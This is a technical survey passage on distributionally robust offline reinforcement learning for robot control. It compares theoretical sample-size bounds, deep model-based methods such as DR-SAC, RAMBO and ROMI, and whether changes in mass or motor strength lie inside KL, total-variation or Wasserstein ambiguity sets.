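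### Comparing the rates

The table gives the number of logged episodes that suffices for a loss of ε with total-variation sets, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Coverage | Sufficient episodes |
|---|---|---|
| P²MPO, Blanchet and colleagues | partial | C₁ · d⁴H⁴ / ε² |
| DROP, Wang and colleagues | partial | C₂ · d²H⁴ / ε² |
| DROP and DRPVI | full | dH⁴ / (κε²) |
| VA-DRPVI, Liu and Xu | full | dH² · min{1/ρ, H}² / (κε²) |

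C₁ and C₂ compare the features in the data with those the best robust policy reaches under any dynamics in the set. Clipping makes C₂ at most d · C₁, so DROP improves on P²MPO by at least a factor of d. κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ over the data, and it is positive only if the data cover every direction of feature space. Since κ can't exceed 1/d, the third row is at best d²H⁴/ε².

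The table omits Ma and colleagues' results because they concern KL sets. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* describes two algorithms, one for logs collected by exploring the features uniformly and one for logs that cover the optimal policy. According to Blanchet and colleagues, the bound grows exponentially with H, as their own KL bound does. Liu and Xu report flaws in the proofs of two main lemmas and of the theorems, and call the assumption about the KL dual variable ambiguous and possibly too strong to be realistic. The d-rectangular model does not depend on those proofs.

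DROP's partial-coverage rate requires at least about 1/d_min episodes, where d_min is the frequency of the rarest logged state-action pair at any time step. The guarantee therefore still depends partly on the number of pairs. A million equally common pairs would require about a million episodes, and with continuous postures no finite number is enough. The more basic theorem behind this rate has no such condition, but it gives the loss in terms of Λ, as the sum of the penalties that π* would incur on its worst path through the ambiguity set.

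### What variance weighting gains

VA-DRPVI adds weights to the regressions, so that records count for less when the value of the next state varies more. A single logged next state is a noisier guide to the mean value in those cases. The algorithm first runs DRPVI on a separate dataset to estimate this variance, then divides each record's squared error by the estimate or by 1, whichever is larger. Wang and colleagues do much the same in a variant called DROP-V.

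Range shrinkage keeps any two values in a robust problem within about 1/ρ of each other, so the variance is at most of order 1/ρ², whereas in ordinary problems it can be as large as order H². With H = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the factor min{1/ρ, H} is 5 instead of 100, which reduces the number of episodes sufficient for the guarantee by a factor of 400.

The theorems guarantee the gain only for very large logs. Liu and Xu's theorem for VA-DRPVI requires more than about d²H⁶/κ episodes, which is 10¹⁵ with ten features, H = 100 and the best possible κ of 0.1. At that size, the formula for plain DRPVI already gives a loss of only about 0.003 on a scale of 100. DROP-V's theorem also requires √d to be at least H, which means at least 10,000 features when H = 100. Giving noisy records less weight may well help on small logs, but these theorems give no evidence that it does.

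Liu and Xu also prove a lower bound. For any radius up to 3/4 and a large enough log, they construct a family of problems such that every algorithm, on at least one of them, loses at least a constant times the variance-weighted penalty sum along the worst path. VA-DRPVI's upper bound is about √d times larger, where d is the number of features, so a gap remains despite the "minimax optimal" in the paper's title. A factor of √d in error corresponds to a factor of d in data, or 100 with 100 features. The worst-path sum appears in both bounds, which supports the more important conclusion that the log has to represent what the best policy would meet under perturbed dynamics.

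Full coverage also rules out states that appear only after the dynamics change. Liu and Xu conjecture that a policy learned from nominal data could be arbitrarily bad if such states exist. The battery pack might create this problem.

### Charging the adversary instead

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) replaces the radius with a penalty λ, as RPQ does, but applies it to each factor separately. Its algorithm, R2PVI, keeps the backward regressions and the factor-by-factor penalty. For KL, the worst-case value of factor i is the first term of the KL dual, with μᵢ as the nominal distribution. Because λ is fixed in advance, R2PVI doesn't have to search for it. It can regress exp(−V(s′)/λ) on the features, take the logarithm of the i-th coefficient and multiply by −λ. The regression averages over records before the logarithm is taken,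 which avoids the double-sampling problem.

However, the logarithm magnifies small errors. If every next state has a value of 100 and λ is 10, the true coefficient is about 0.000045. Overestimating it by another 0.000045 lowers the computed value from 100 to about 93. Blanchet and colleagues' KL bound reflects this sensitivity in its factor exp(H/λ_min), where λ_min is an assumed lower limit on the dual variable.

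### Q-learning with two penalties

Zhang and colleagues dispense with both the model and the dual variable. They modify Q-learning, which keeps one number per state-action pair and moves it a little towards a new target each time that pair appears in the log. Their update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · V(s′) − γ · κ(V) − b ],

where η is a step size, b is a penalty that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the pair's count, and κ(V), unrelated to the eigenvalue above, is a penalty for changed dynamics. The learner doesn't need the exact worst case. Any κ will do if the nominal mean of V minus κ(V) never exceeds the worst-case mean, though a needlessly large κ makes the policy overcautious.

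Their theorems cover sets that limit a norm of the change in the next-state probabilities. Total variation is one example, and for a radius ρ the penalty is

κ(V) = ρ · (V_max − V_min),

where V_max and V_min are the highest and lowest values in the whole table. (The paper's list of closed forms has the entries for this norm and for the maximum norm the wrong way round, judging by its general formula.) In the running example of a step with a 0.1 chance of a fall, V_max = 10, V_min = 0 and ρ = 0.1, so κ is 1. An upright record contributes 9 and a fall −1, and their weighted mean is the correct worst-case value, 8.

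This works because the formula ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative. If another state in the table has value 50, κ rises to 5 and the estimate drops to 4, even though this step never leads to that state. For total variation, ignoring this rule is harmless only if every state-action pair leads to the best state in the table with probability at least ρ. A robot can reach very few of its possible postures within one control step, so no positive radius is small enough to meet this condition, although Zhang and colleagues say that the relaxation is harmless when the radius is small.

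In the relaxed problem, if the radius is the same everywhere, the penalty κ(V) is the same for every state-action pair. In the discounted case, it then lowers all values by γκ/(1 − γ) and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the best policy for the relaxed set is the best ordinary policy. The penalty can change that policy if the designer gives riskier steps a larger radius, or if episodes end early, because no further penalties apply after an episode ends. In the finite-horizon algorithm, V starts at zero and can only rise, which may also affect the ranking. For chi-square sets, κ is √(ρ · variance), which differs between pairs even at a fixed radius, so it favours steps with lower variance. However, this penalty requires an estimate of the variance, and the sample-size theorems do not cover it.

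For a single long log in the discounted setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that about SC/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) transitions are enough, where S is the number of states and C is the largest ratio between the best robust policy's visit frequency under any dynamics in the set and the frequency in the data. For episodes of H steps, the bound is H⁶SC/ε². They say this matches model-based results except in its dependence on the horizon, though Shi and Chi's bound is for KL sets. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best one for the relaxed set, which may not be the set the designer wanted. The single log must also come from a process that keeps returning to all the states it visits, a condition that fails if, for example, a robot falls, cannot get up and is not reset.

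Q-learning's main advantage is that it uses less memory. With a million states and ten actions, it stores about 10⁷ numbers, compared with 10¹³ for a full table of transition probabilities. This somewhat overstates the saving, because an estimated model has at most one non-zero entry per logged transition and a program need not store the zeros. In either case, the bound in the guarantee grows with the number of states S, so the guarantee does not cover continuous postures.

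Zhang and colleagues add the mismatch penalty to conservative Q-learning (CQL), a deep offline method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the logged data. They report better average scores than plain CQL in perturbed versions of CartPole, but they prove no guarantee for the combined method.

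## Deep-learning methods that learn a model and plan against its worst case

The linear methods need features in which the dynamics are a blend of a few factors, and nobody has such features for a walking robot. A neural network can learn its own representation of the robot's postures from the logged data. The algorithms in this section train networks to predict what happens next, or how good it will be, and then plan for an outcome worse than the predicted one. DR-SAC puts a ball of fixed radius around a learned model, much as the tabular methods do. Most of the others let an adversary retrain the model or choose among several, and limit the adversary by how well its model fits the logged data.

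### DR-SAC step by step

Cui and colleagues presented DR-SAC (distributionally robust soft actor-critic) at ICLR 2026. It modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep method that uses two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor outputs a distribution over actions, so the program does not have to search all possible torques for the best one.

"Soft" refers to a bonus for acting randomly. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(s) = E[−log π(a | s)], which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices. SAC maximises the expected discounted sum of r + α · H(s), where the temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The value of a state then becomes

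V(s) = E[ Q(s, a) − α · log π(a | s) ], with a drawn from the policy.

DR-SAC maximises the worst case of this sum over a KL ambiguity set, so its critic learns the KL dual with the soft V in place of the usual one. Each training step does the following:

1. Update a variational autoencoder on the logged transitions. Its encoder compresses a next state into a few random numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the next state from those numbers together with s and a.
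2. For each state-action pair in the batch, feed the decoder fresh random numbers to generate m next states.
3. Update a network g(s, a), which supplies the dual variable λ for every pair, so as to maximise the average of the KL dual over the batch.
4. Update the value network and the Q-networks, using the dual at λ = g(s, a) as the worst-case next value in the Q-networks' targets.
5. Move the actor towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), and adjust the temperature.

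Step 2 addresses the double-sampling problem. In the earlier example, using one next state per pair gives 8.45 on average instead of 8. Using ten generated next states gives about 8.07, provided the autoencoder generates falls at the right rate. The autoencoder predicts only one step ahead from pairs in the log, so its errors do not build up over a long simulated run.

Step 3 uses the same theorem as robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) to replace a separate search for λ at every pair with one search over functions. Cui and colleagues compared the two approaches on Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a rod. Solving for λ at every pair took 260 minutes for 8,000 training steps, while learning the function took 4.7 minutes for 10,000 steps and produced about equally robust policies. They also tried other generative models. Diffusion models worked about as well as the autoencoder on Pendulum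 but took at least 4.5 times as long to train, and normalizing flows were unstable even when the physics didn't change.

The KL ball represents changed dynamics, and its radius does not depend on how many records a state-action pair has. Cui and colleagues chose the radius by grid search, settling on values between 0.2 and 0.75. DR-SAC handles scarce data separately, by training two to five Q-networks and using the lowest of their estimates when it updates the value network and the actor.

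### What the convergence proof covers

Cui and colleagues prove that the robust soft update is a contraction, that each policy update leaves the worst-case soft value at least as high as before, and that the policies converge to the best robust one. The proof assumes finitely many actions, which keeps values bounded because the entropy of a policy over |A| actions lies between 0 and log |A|. With continuous torques, the entropy goes to minus infinity as the policy concentrates on a single torque. The theorem doesn't cover any of the five tasks in their experiments, because all five have continuous actions. Cui and colleagues point out that the proof for the original SAC also assumes finitely many actions, although SAC is used with continuous ones.

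The proof also assumes that the nominal dynamics are known and the worst case is exact. An appendix bounds the loss from planning with an estimated model instead. If the KL divergence between the true and estimated nominal distributions is at most ε₁² at every pair, and both allow the same next states, the worst-case soft value falls short of the best by at most

2γ · ε₁ · V_max · exp(V_max/λ_min) / ( ρ(1 − γ) ),

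where V_max is the largest possible value. The proof sets λ_min no higher than ½. At γ = 0.99 with rewards up to 1, V_max is at least 100, so the exponential is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. No model that an engineer could train would make this bound informative. It also contains no sample size, so it doesn't say how long a log the autoencoder needs.

### Training time

Cui and colleagues timed DR-SAC, RFQI and their non-robust counterparts on one older graphics card. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a small spacecraft and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

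| Training time in minutes | Cartpole | LunarLander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| DR-SAC | 4 | 36 | 32 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 7 | 17 | 14 |
| RFQI | 93 | 238 | 159 |

RFQI took 5 to 23 times as long to train as DR-SAC. Making SAC robust roughly doubled its training time, while making fitted Q-iteration robust multiplied its training time by 11 to 14.

Most of the difference comes from fitting the dual function. RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps on it in every update, and DR-SAC takes 5. On LunarLander, cutting RFQI's steps to 5 reduced its training time from 238 minutes to 12, less than DR-SAC needs. But its score dropped sharply, even on the unaltered lander.

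Cui and colleagues attribute this to the structure of RFQI's loss. Part of the reason may be that the KL dual is less sensitive to a badly fitted dual variable. In the example, where both duals should give 8, halving or doubling the correct λ gives 7.6 or 7.7, while halving or doubling the correct total-variation cap gives 4 or 7.

### An adversary that retrains the model

The remaining model-based methods were developed from ordinary offline reinforcement learning. They fit a network to the logged data by maximum likelihood, then train the policy on short simulated runs that start from logged states. The policy can learn to go wherever the model wrongly predicts a high reward, a problem called model exploitation.

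*RAMBO-RL* (2022) imposes pessimism by altering the learned model during training. It builds on the set proposed by Uehara and Sun, which limits the model's average error over the log, and it replaces the hard limit with a weight w:

max over policies π of min over models P of { w · (return of π in P) − (average log-likelihood of the logged transitions under P) }.

The adversary may change any of the model's parameters. Its objective rewards predicting that the policy's actions lead to low-value states, while the likelihood term penalizes predictions that contradict the records. There is no direct penalty where there are no records, so the model can predict that a lunge absent from the records ends in a fall. The justification is a result for the hard limit and, as with the tabular confidence sets, it concerns estimation error. If the set of models contains the recorded robot's dynamics,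 a policy's worst-case return over the set is a lower bound on its return on that robot.

In practice the adversary is hard to control. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, noticed that RAMBO's published weight on the adversarial term was only 0.0003. They retrained it with other weights on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the estimated Q-values looked much the same at weights of 0 (no adversary), 0.0003 and 0.005, so the published setting hardly affected them. At 0.05 and 0.1 they diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

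Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticize RAMBO's alternating updates to the policy and the model. Each policy update treats the model as fixed, although the model will respond to the new policy, and they note that this procedure has no convergence guarantee. Their algorithm, ROMBRL, makes the policy the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. It uses second derivatives to correct the policy's gradient for how the worst-case model would shift. It also adjusts the weight automatically to keep the average KL divergence from the best-fitting model within a hard limit ε. Known results for such games guarantee convergence to a local equilibrium only if the algorithm starts close enough to it and the step sizes shrink suitably.

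Chen and colleagues also report errors in two lemmas behind a similar method of Uehara and Sun's, and prove their own bound. If the set contains the true dynamics, the learned policy's return on the recorded system falls short of any rival policy's by at most

√C/(1 − γ)² · √( 4ε + c · ( √(L/N) + L/N ) ),

where N is the number of transitions, c is a constant and L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. C compares the models' errors along the rival policy's path with their errors on the log, so one good, well-covered policy is enough. Even if ε were zero, the bound would fall only as N to the power −¼, and halving it would take 16 times as much data.

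The limit ε also has to be large enough for the set to contain the true dynamics. For models that predict a Gaussian distribution, Chen and colleagues derive an ε of order (U · d²/N) · log(U · d/δ), where N is the number of records in the log, U is the number of distinct state-action pairs among them, d is the dimension of the state and δ is the failure probability. The formula holds as the number of records of every pair grows. In a robot's log almost every pair occurs once, so U is about N and ε does not shrink as the log grows. The theorem also covers only the system that produced the log, although Chen and colleagues want a policy that withstands disturbances at deployment.

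Qiao and colleagues propose a different replacement, ROMI. Its adversary may move each logged next state by up to a distance ξ. ROMI samples states within that distance, finds the lowest value among them, and trains the model to predict states with about that value. A model trained only to match values could predict absurd postures, so a second network assigns weights to the logged transitions and the model fits the weighted log. The model then becomes pessimistic because some real transitions have more weight than others. Training stayed stable for ξ from 0.01 to 10, and larger distances gave lower Q-values.

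The ROMI paper derives this adversary from a Wasserstein ambiguity set. It states that the worst case over the set equals the average, over nominal next states, of the lowest value within distance ξ of each. This is not true in general, because a basic Wasserstein adversary can move a little probability a long way, while ROMI's can move each outcome by at most ξ. In the running example, if the upright and fallen states are 5 units apart and the radius is 0.5, the Wasserstein worst case is 8. ROMI's formula gives 9, because no fallen state is within 0.5 units of an upright one.

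Qiao and colleagues also prove that the learned Q-values stay within a certain distance of the true ones. The upper limit allows the learned values to exceed the true ones by an amount that grows with ξ in their analysis, so the result does not establish that the estimates are pessimistic.

### An adversary that chooses among models

Retraining a model against every new policy is slow. A cheaper approach trains several models once and lets the adversary choose among their predictions.

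*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) starts from a belief, a probability distribution over possible dynamics. At every step of a simulated run, the algorithm draws M candidate models from the belief, and the adversary uses the k-th worst of them for the current policy. Suppose the belief gives equal weight to two models, in which a brisk step leads to a fall 5% and 25% of the time. If staying upright earns a reward of 100 and falling earns 0, the step's expected reward is 95 under the first model and 75 under the second, or 85 on average. With M = 2 and k = 1, the adversary uses the worse of two draws, which is the second model three quarters of the time, so the expected reward is 80.

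Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting value update is a contraction and that the game is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a reweighted belief. In the example, the bad model's weight rises from ½ to ¾. In general, the reweighting most favours models near the (k − 1)/(M − 1) quantile of value. Raising M makes the evaluation more pessimistic, and raising k makes it less so. By contrast, evaluation in a robust Markov decision process depends only on the worst member of its set, however implausible that member is, which Guo and colleagues consider needlessly conservative.

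They also object to methods that subtract a penalty wherever the models disagree. Two models may predict different next postures from which the robot does equally well, in which case the disagreement doesn't matter. Their adversary ignores such differences because it compares the values of the predictions.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MICRO*, apply the idea only to imagined data. Their conservative Bellman operator uses the ordinary update for logged transitions and a robust one for transitions that the model generated. In the robust update, each network in an ensemble predicts a next state, and the program subtracts

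β · ( value of a typical predicted next state − lowest value among the predictions ),

where β is a tuning coefficient. Liu and colleagues derive this from a Wasserstein set by the same step as Qiao and colleagues, so it too can understate the Wasserstein worst case. The models are never retrained, and training took about 13 hours on average, compared with about 36 for RAMBO.

The theorem for MICRO compares the policy MICRO learns with any other policy on the system that produced the log. The bound has terms for sampling error, model error and the difference in penalties. The model-error term includes coverage coefficients for both policies. Nobody knows before training which policy the algorithm will learn, so good coverage of a single strong policy is not enough to make the bound small. Liu and colleagues also intend the operator to handle the gap between a simulator and reality, but the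 theorem does not cover a second system.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, give the adversary a simpler choice. For each value update, it picks the ensemble member with the lowest predicted target. The policy is also charged for moving away from a reference policy μ, so the next state's value becomes

α · log E[ exp(Q(s′, b)/α) ], with b drawn from μ.

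This is a smoothed maximum over actions, which is close to the ordinary maximum when α is small. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference.

Lin and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction, that the worst-case return over the set never falls between rounds, and that the policies converge to the best robust policy. The first policy must give every action some probability, because the penalty for moving away from μ would otherwise permanently exclude some actions. These results assume exact updates and apply to the worst case over whatever set the designer supplies. They do not establish that an ensemble's predictions include the real robot's dynamics.

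The paper criticises rectangular sets as too conservative because they let the adversary choose the dynamics separately at each state-action pair. But an adversary that picks a new ensemble member at every update has the same freedom. If one member models a slippery floor and another a weak motor, the robot can face the slippery floor in one posture and the weak motor in the next.

### Worst-case values instead of worst-case dynamics

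*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) has an adversary choose Q-values and leaves the dynamics out altogether. Its method, ERSAC, is for discrete actions. Each state has a set of plausible vectors of Q-values for the available actions, and the adversary chooses the vector that gives the policy's actions the lowest expected value. ERSAC then uses that value.

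Suppose one Q-network values a brisk step at 95 and a cautious one at 60, while another values them at 70 and 85. A box (rectangular) set lets the adversary take the lowest value for each action separately, giving 70 and 60, so the best policy is always to step briskly, which is worth 70. A convex-hull set makes the adversary use one network, or a blend of the two, for both actions. A policy that steps briskly half the time is then worth 77.5 under either network. Randomising helps with the convex hull but not with the box, because the hull prevents the adversary from choosing each action's value separately.

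Chenreddy and Delage prove that the box set reproduces SAC-N, an earlier method that uses the lowest value from N Q-networks. DR-SAC also uses the lowest value from its two to five Q-networks, so in effect it combines a box of Q-values to guard against scarce data with a KL ball to guard against changed dynamics. Chenreddy and Delage mainly use an ellipsoid fitted to the mean and covariance of sampled Q-vectors. Instead of an ensemble, they can use a single network that generates each sample from a random input. They warn that the training loss can shrink the spread of these vectors to zero, which would remove the pessimism, and that early stopping or some other regularisation is needed to prevent this.

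### Narrow sets where the data are plentiful

The table compares what each adversary can do. PMDB is the method of Guo and colleagues, and RRPI is that of Lin and colleagues.

| Method | What the adversary chooses | What limits it | What the set represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | next-state probabilities | fixed KL radius | changed dynamics |
| RAMBO | model parameters | likelihood of the log | estimation error |
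| ROMBRL | model parameters | average KL divergence over the log | estimation error |
| ROMI | a state near each logged next state | fixed distance | estimation error by intent, but can represent both |
| PMDB | one of several sampled models | belief over dynamics | estimation error, or both with a wider belief |
| MICRO | one of several predicted next states | spread of the ensemble | estimation error, though meant for both |
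| RRPI | one ensemble member | spread of the ensemble | estimation error |
| ERSAC | Q-values | spread of the Q-vectors | estimation error |

Lin and colleagues explain that when an ensemble is used directly, its members make similar predictions in regions that the logged data covers well, so the robust update there is almost the same as the ordinary one. Like the tabular confidence sets, an ensemble therefore leaves out the changes in dynamics that a heavier body causes in the postures the first robot visited most.

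In the earlier example, the brisk step is worth 100 if the robot stays upright and the cautious step is worth 90. On the recorded robot, the chances of a fall are 5% and 4%. If the log has 10,000 brisk steps and 100 cautious ones, and five models disagree by about as much as the sampling error, the chances under the most pessimistic model will typically be about 5.25% and 6.3%. The steps then have expected values of 94.7 and 84.3, so using the most pessimistic model widens the brisk step's lead from 8.6 to 10.4. But on the heavier robot, where the chances of a fall are 25% and 8%, the cautious step is better by 7.8.

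A larger penalty would not fix this. A coefficient of 80 would lower the brisk step's value from 95 to the correct 75, but it would also lower the cautious step's value by about 160. The ensemble disagrees most where records are few, which need not be where the two robots differ most.

Neither DR-SAC's fixed KL radius nor ROMI's distance ξ shrinks as more data is collected. In MICRO, the size of the uncertainty set varies with how much the models disagree, which Liu and colleagues consider an advantage because it avoids unnecessary caution. D4RL scores cannot show which choice is better for a changed robot, because the standard evaluation runs each policy on the same simulated robot that produced the data. ROMI's total score of 953.5 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 804.1 for RAMBO, is therefore evidence about how well the methods handle limited data.

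PMDB also offers a way to include the second robot, because Guo and colleagues let the designer choose any distribution over dynamics as the belief. The engineers could fill it with models of robots carrying different loads, if they had a simulator in which they could vary the mass. They would then have to skip the usual step of updating the belief on the log, because ten thousand brisk steps from the light robot would rule out nearly every model of a heavy one.

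## How a change of mass, friction or actuator strength relates to the ambiguity set

A worst-case return is a lower bound on a particular robot's return only if that robot's dynamics lie inside the ambiguity set. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) attach this condition to their guarantee in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*. But papers in this field tend to motivate their sets with physical changes. Cui and colleagues, for example, list parameter variations among the causes of mismatch, then assume that the deployed dynamics lie in a KL ball. Whether a heavier robot's dynamics lie in such a ball can be worked out from the definitions of the distances, and depends mostly on how noisy the dynamics are.

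### A deterministic simulator

MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Hopper and Half-Cheetah, computes exactly one next state from a state and a set of torques. For example, suppose a body of mass 1 slides on a frictionless track, and a push adds 0.1 to its velocity in one control step. If the mass is 1.2, the same push adds only 0.0833, so the body ends the step 0.0167 slower.

Both next-state distributions put all their probability on one point, and the points differ, so the total-variation distance between them is 1. The KL divergence is infinite because the nominal dynamics give the heavier body's next state a probability of zero. No KL ball therefore contains the change, nor does any total-variation ball of radius below 1. A total-variation ball of radius 1 contains it, but also contains all other dynamics. Neither distance depends on the size of the change, so a mass of 1.0001 is as far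 from the nominal dynamics as a mass of 10.

Changing friction, damping or joint stiffness also shifts the next state to a different point wherever the parameter affects the motion. For example, extra damping shifts the next state of a moving joint but has no effect on a joint at rest.

Two control theory papers, *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2018), favor Wasserstein sets partly because some other ambiguity sets exclude new outcomes. Both papers consider distributions estimated from samples, but a simulator's single next state is an extreme case of the same problem.

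Ghosh and colleagues consider the same property an advantage, because learning then needs no data on states that the nominal dynamics never reach. In a deterministic simulator, however, a heavier body always leads to next states that the nominal dynamics would not produce from the same state and action.

### An ordinary update with a smaller discount factor

What does the total-variation update guard against, then, if not a heavier body? When an action has only one possible next state s′, the adversary moves ρ of the probability from s′ to the worst state. If that is a fail state with value 0, the robust update becomes

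Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − ρ) · V(s′).

This is ordinary value iteration with discount factor γ(1 − ρ), and it does not depend on where the next state would have been at another mass. Panaganti and colleagues chose ρ = 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper. With γ = 0.99, that gives a discount factor of 0.495 and an effective horizon of about two steps. Their Half-Cheetah radius of 0.3 gives about three. A reward ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.0009 when the discount factor is 0.495, compared with 0.90 when it is 0.99.

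The equivalence also follows from a result in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. If the lowest value is zero, the total-variation worst case equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over a different set. In that set, only next states that are possible under the nominal dynamics can occur, and no probability is more than 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal value. For the step with a 0.1 chance of a fall and ρ = 0.1, the chance can rise to 0.111. The worst case over this set is then 8.89, and 0.9 × 8.89 = 8, as before. If only one next state is possible, its probability stays at 1, so the total-variation worst case is 1 − ρ times its value.

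*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reaches the equivalence by starting with an offline learner that uses a lower discount factor than the one that defines its task. The paper proves that lowering γ to (1 − ε)γ gives the best worst-case policy over dynamics that follow the nominal ones with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary distribution otherwise. The result also holds for random dynamics and needs no fail state. The worst state is the same for every state-action pair, so its value only adds a constant to the Q-function.

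For random dynamics, the total-variation ball gives a lower worst-case value than this mixture set because its adversary also chooses which outcomes lose probability. In the example with the fall, the total-variation ball gives 8 and the mixture set gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With a single next state, the two sets give the same value.

Hu and colleagues also tested lower discount factors on unaltered simulated robots. One of their algorithms was BCQ, on which Panaganti and colleagues built RFQI. On Hopper, with a log of 50 medium-quality trajectories and 100 noisy ones, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised BCQ's score from 1.0 to 41.6. Without the noisy trajectories, the same change lowered the score from 52.8 to 40.3. A smaller discount factor can therefore be a useful precaution against poor data, though Hu and colleagues call it coarse because a single number affects every state-action pair. Lowering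 γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a radius of about 0.09, and lowering it to 0.95 corresponds to about 0.04. Both are far smaller than RFQI's radii.

A shorter horizon does not obviously make a controller more careful. In CartPole, every step with the pole up earns a reward of 1, so a policy that never drops the pole is optimal at any discount factor, and the exact robust problem has the same solution as the ordinary one. But a short horizon makes that policy much harder to find by regression. At a discount factor of 0.495, dropping the pole after 20 steps instead of never lowers the discounted return by about 0.0000015 out of a maximum of about 2, far less than any realistic fitting error. In Hopper, where forward speed also earns reward, an exact solution at this discount factor would put heavy weight on speed in the next few steps and hardly any on a fall one second later.

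### What an inexact dual network may do

RFQI's neural networks solve the update only approximately, and the errors may help here because an error in either direction acts as a penalty. When each state-action pair has only one next state, the best cap g(s, a) is V(s′). If the network's cap is too high by e, the worst-case value in the regression target drops by ρe, and if it is too low by e, the value drops by (1 − ρ)e.

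The penalty probably varies across state-action pairs. The dual network is small and its targets keep changing during training, so it will tend to give similar caps to similar pairs. Its errors should then be largest where similar pairs lead to next states of very different value, such as a posture where leaning slightly further leads to a fall instead of a recovery. A small shift caused by extra mass could also do the most damage in these places.

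Suppose the log contains ten nearly identical steps in a deterministic simulator, and ρ = 0.5. Seven lead to a state worth 10, and three, taken with slightly more lean, lead to a fall worth 0. With the exact cap for each step, the worst-case values are 5 and 0, which average 3.5. If the network assigns one cap to all ten steps, the loss is smallest when that cap is 10, and the values become 5 and −5, which average 2. A steadier step that always leads to a state worth 7 has a worst-case value of 3.5 either way, so it scores higher than the average of the ten steps under the shared cap but the same under exact caps.

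This works fully only if the Q-network also averages over the ten steps, but RFQI's larger Q-networks may distinguish between those steps. The argument is an inference from the loss function. Testing it would require comparing the trained caps with the values of the logged next states.

Grouping states into a table can blur the dynamics in a similar way. With velocity cells 0.1 wide, the push always moves the unit mass up exactly one cell. If starting velocities are spread evenly within a cell, the body of mass 1.2 stays in its cell one time in six. The total-variation distance is then only 0.167, but the KL divergence is still infinite because the unit mass never stays in its cell.

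### Noisy dynamics

Real robots and some simulators add noise of their own. If the sliding body's velocity after a push has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the heavier mass shifts its mean by Δ, the distances are

TV = 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1 and KL = Δ²/(2σ²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For Δ = 0.0167 they come to:

| Noise σ | TV | KL | Chi-square | Wasserstein |
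|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.0167 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.39 | 15 | 0.0167 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.0167 |

The change in mass is the same in every row. Only the Wasserstein distance, measured here in units of velocity, stays the same too.

A KL radius therefore has no physical meaning without a specified noise level. At a radius of 0.2, the smallest that Cui and colleagues settled on, the ball covers masses up to about 2.7 if σ is 0.1, but only up to about 1.07 if σ is 0.01. The KL divergence also adds up across joints with independent noise, so if ten such joints each shift by 0.0167, it is ten times the value in the table.

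When the dynamics are noisy, a KL set can describe a heavier body rather well. Suppose the value of the next state rises in proportion to its velocity. The KL worst case reweights the next-state distribution exponentially, which for a Gaussian shifts the mean by σ√(2ρ) and leaves the spread unchanged. With σ = 0.1 and a radius of 0.0139, the worst-case body ends the step 0.0167 slower, exactly as a body of mass 1.2 would. The worst case in the smallest total-variation ball that contains the same body instead sends 7% of the probability to the fail state at every step.

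The radius needed to cover a given change in mass also depends on the action. Raising the mass from 1 to 1.2 removes a sixth of the velocity a push adds. With σ = 0.1, a push ten times as strong gives the distances in the table's middle row, except for the Wasserstein distance, which grows tenfold. When the body coasts without a push, all the distances are zero. A ball with the same radius for every state and action must be large enough for the strongest push, so it is larger than weaker pushes need, and the adversary can exploit the excess. Damping follows a different pattern because its effect grows with the joint's speed, not with the torque.

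### Weak motors and random actions

Robustness tests often group two changes under actuator faults, but only one of them is close to the nominal dynamics in total variation, and it is not reduced motor strength. At 80% strength, a command for torque a produces 0.8a, which for the sliding body is the same as raising the mass by a factor of 1.25. In a deterministic simulator, the next state is a single point that differs from the nominal one, so the total-variation distance is again 1.

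If instead a random action b replaces the chosen one with probability ε, the next-state distribution becomes a mixture:

(1 − ε) · P(s′ | s, a) + ε · (average of P(s′ | s, b) over actions b).

When a random action replaces the chosen one with probability ε, at most ε of the transition probability moves, so a total-variation ball of radius ε contains the changed dynamics even without noise. CartPole has only two actions, so the random action matches the chosen one half the time, and the distance is at most ε/2. A ball of radius ρ = 0.5 therefore contains the dynamics for every replacement rate. In a deterministic simulator, a KL ball contains them only when ε = 0, because the other action leads to a state that the chosen one never reaches.

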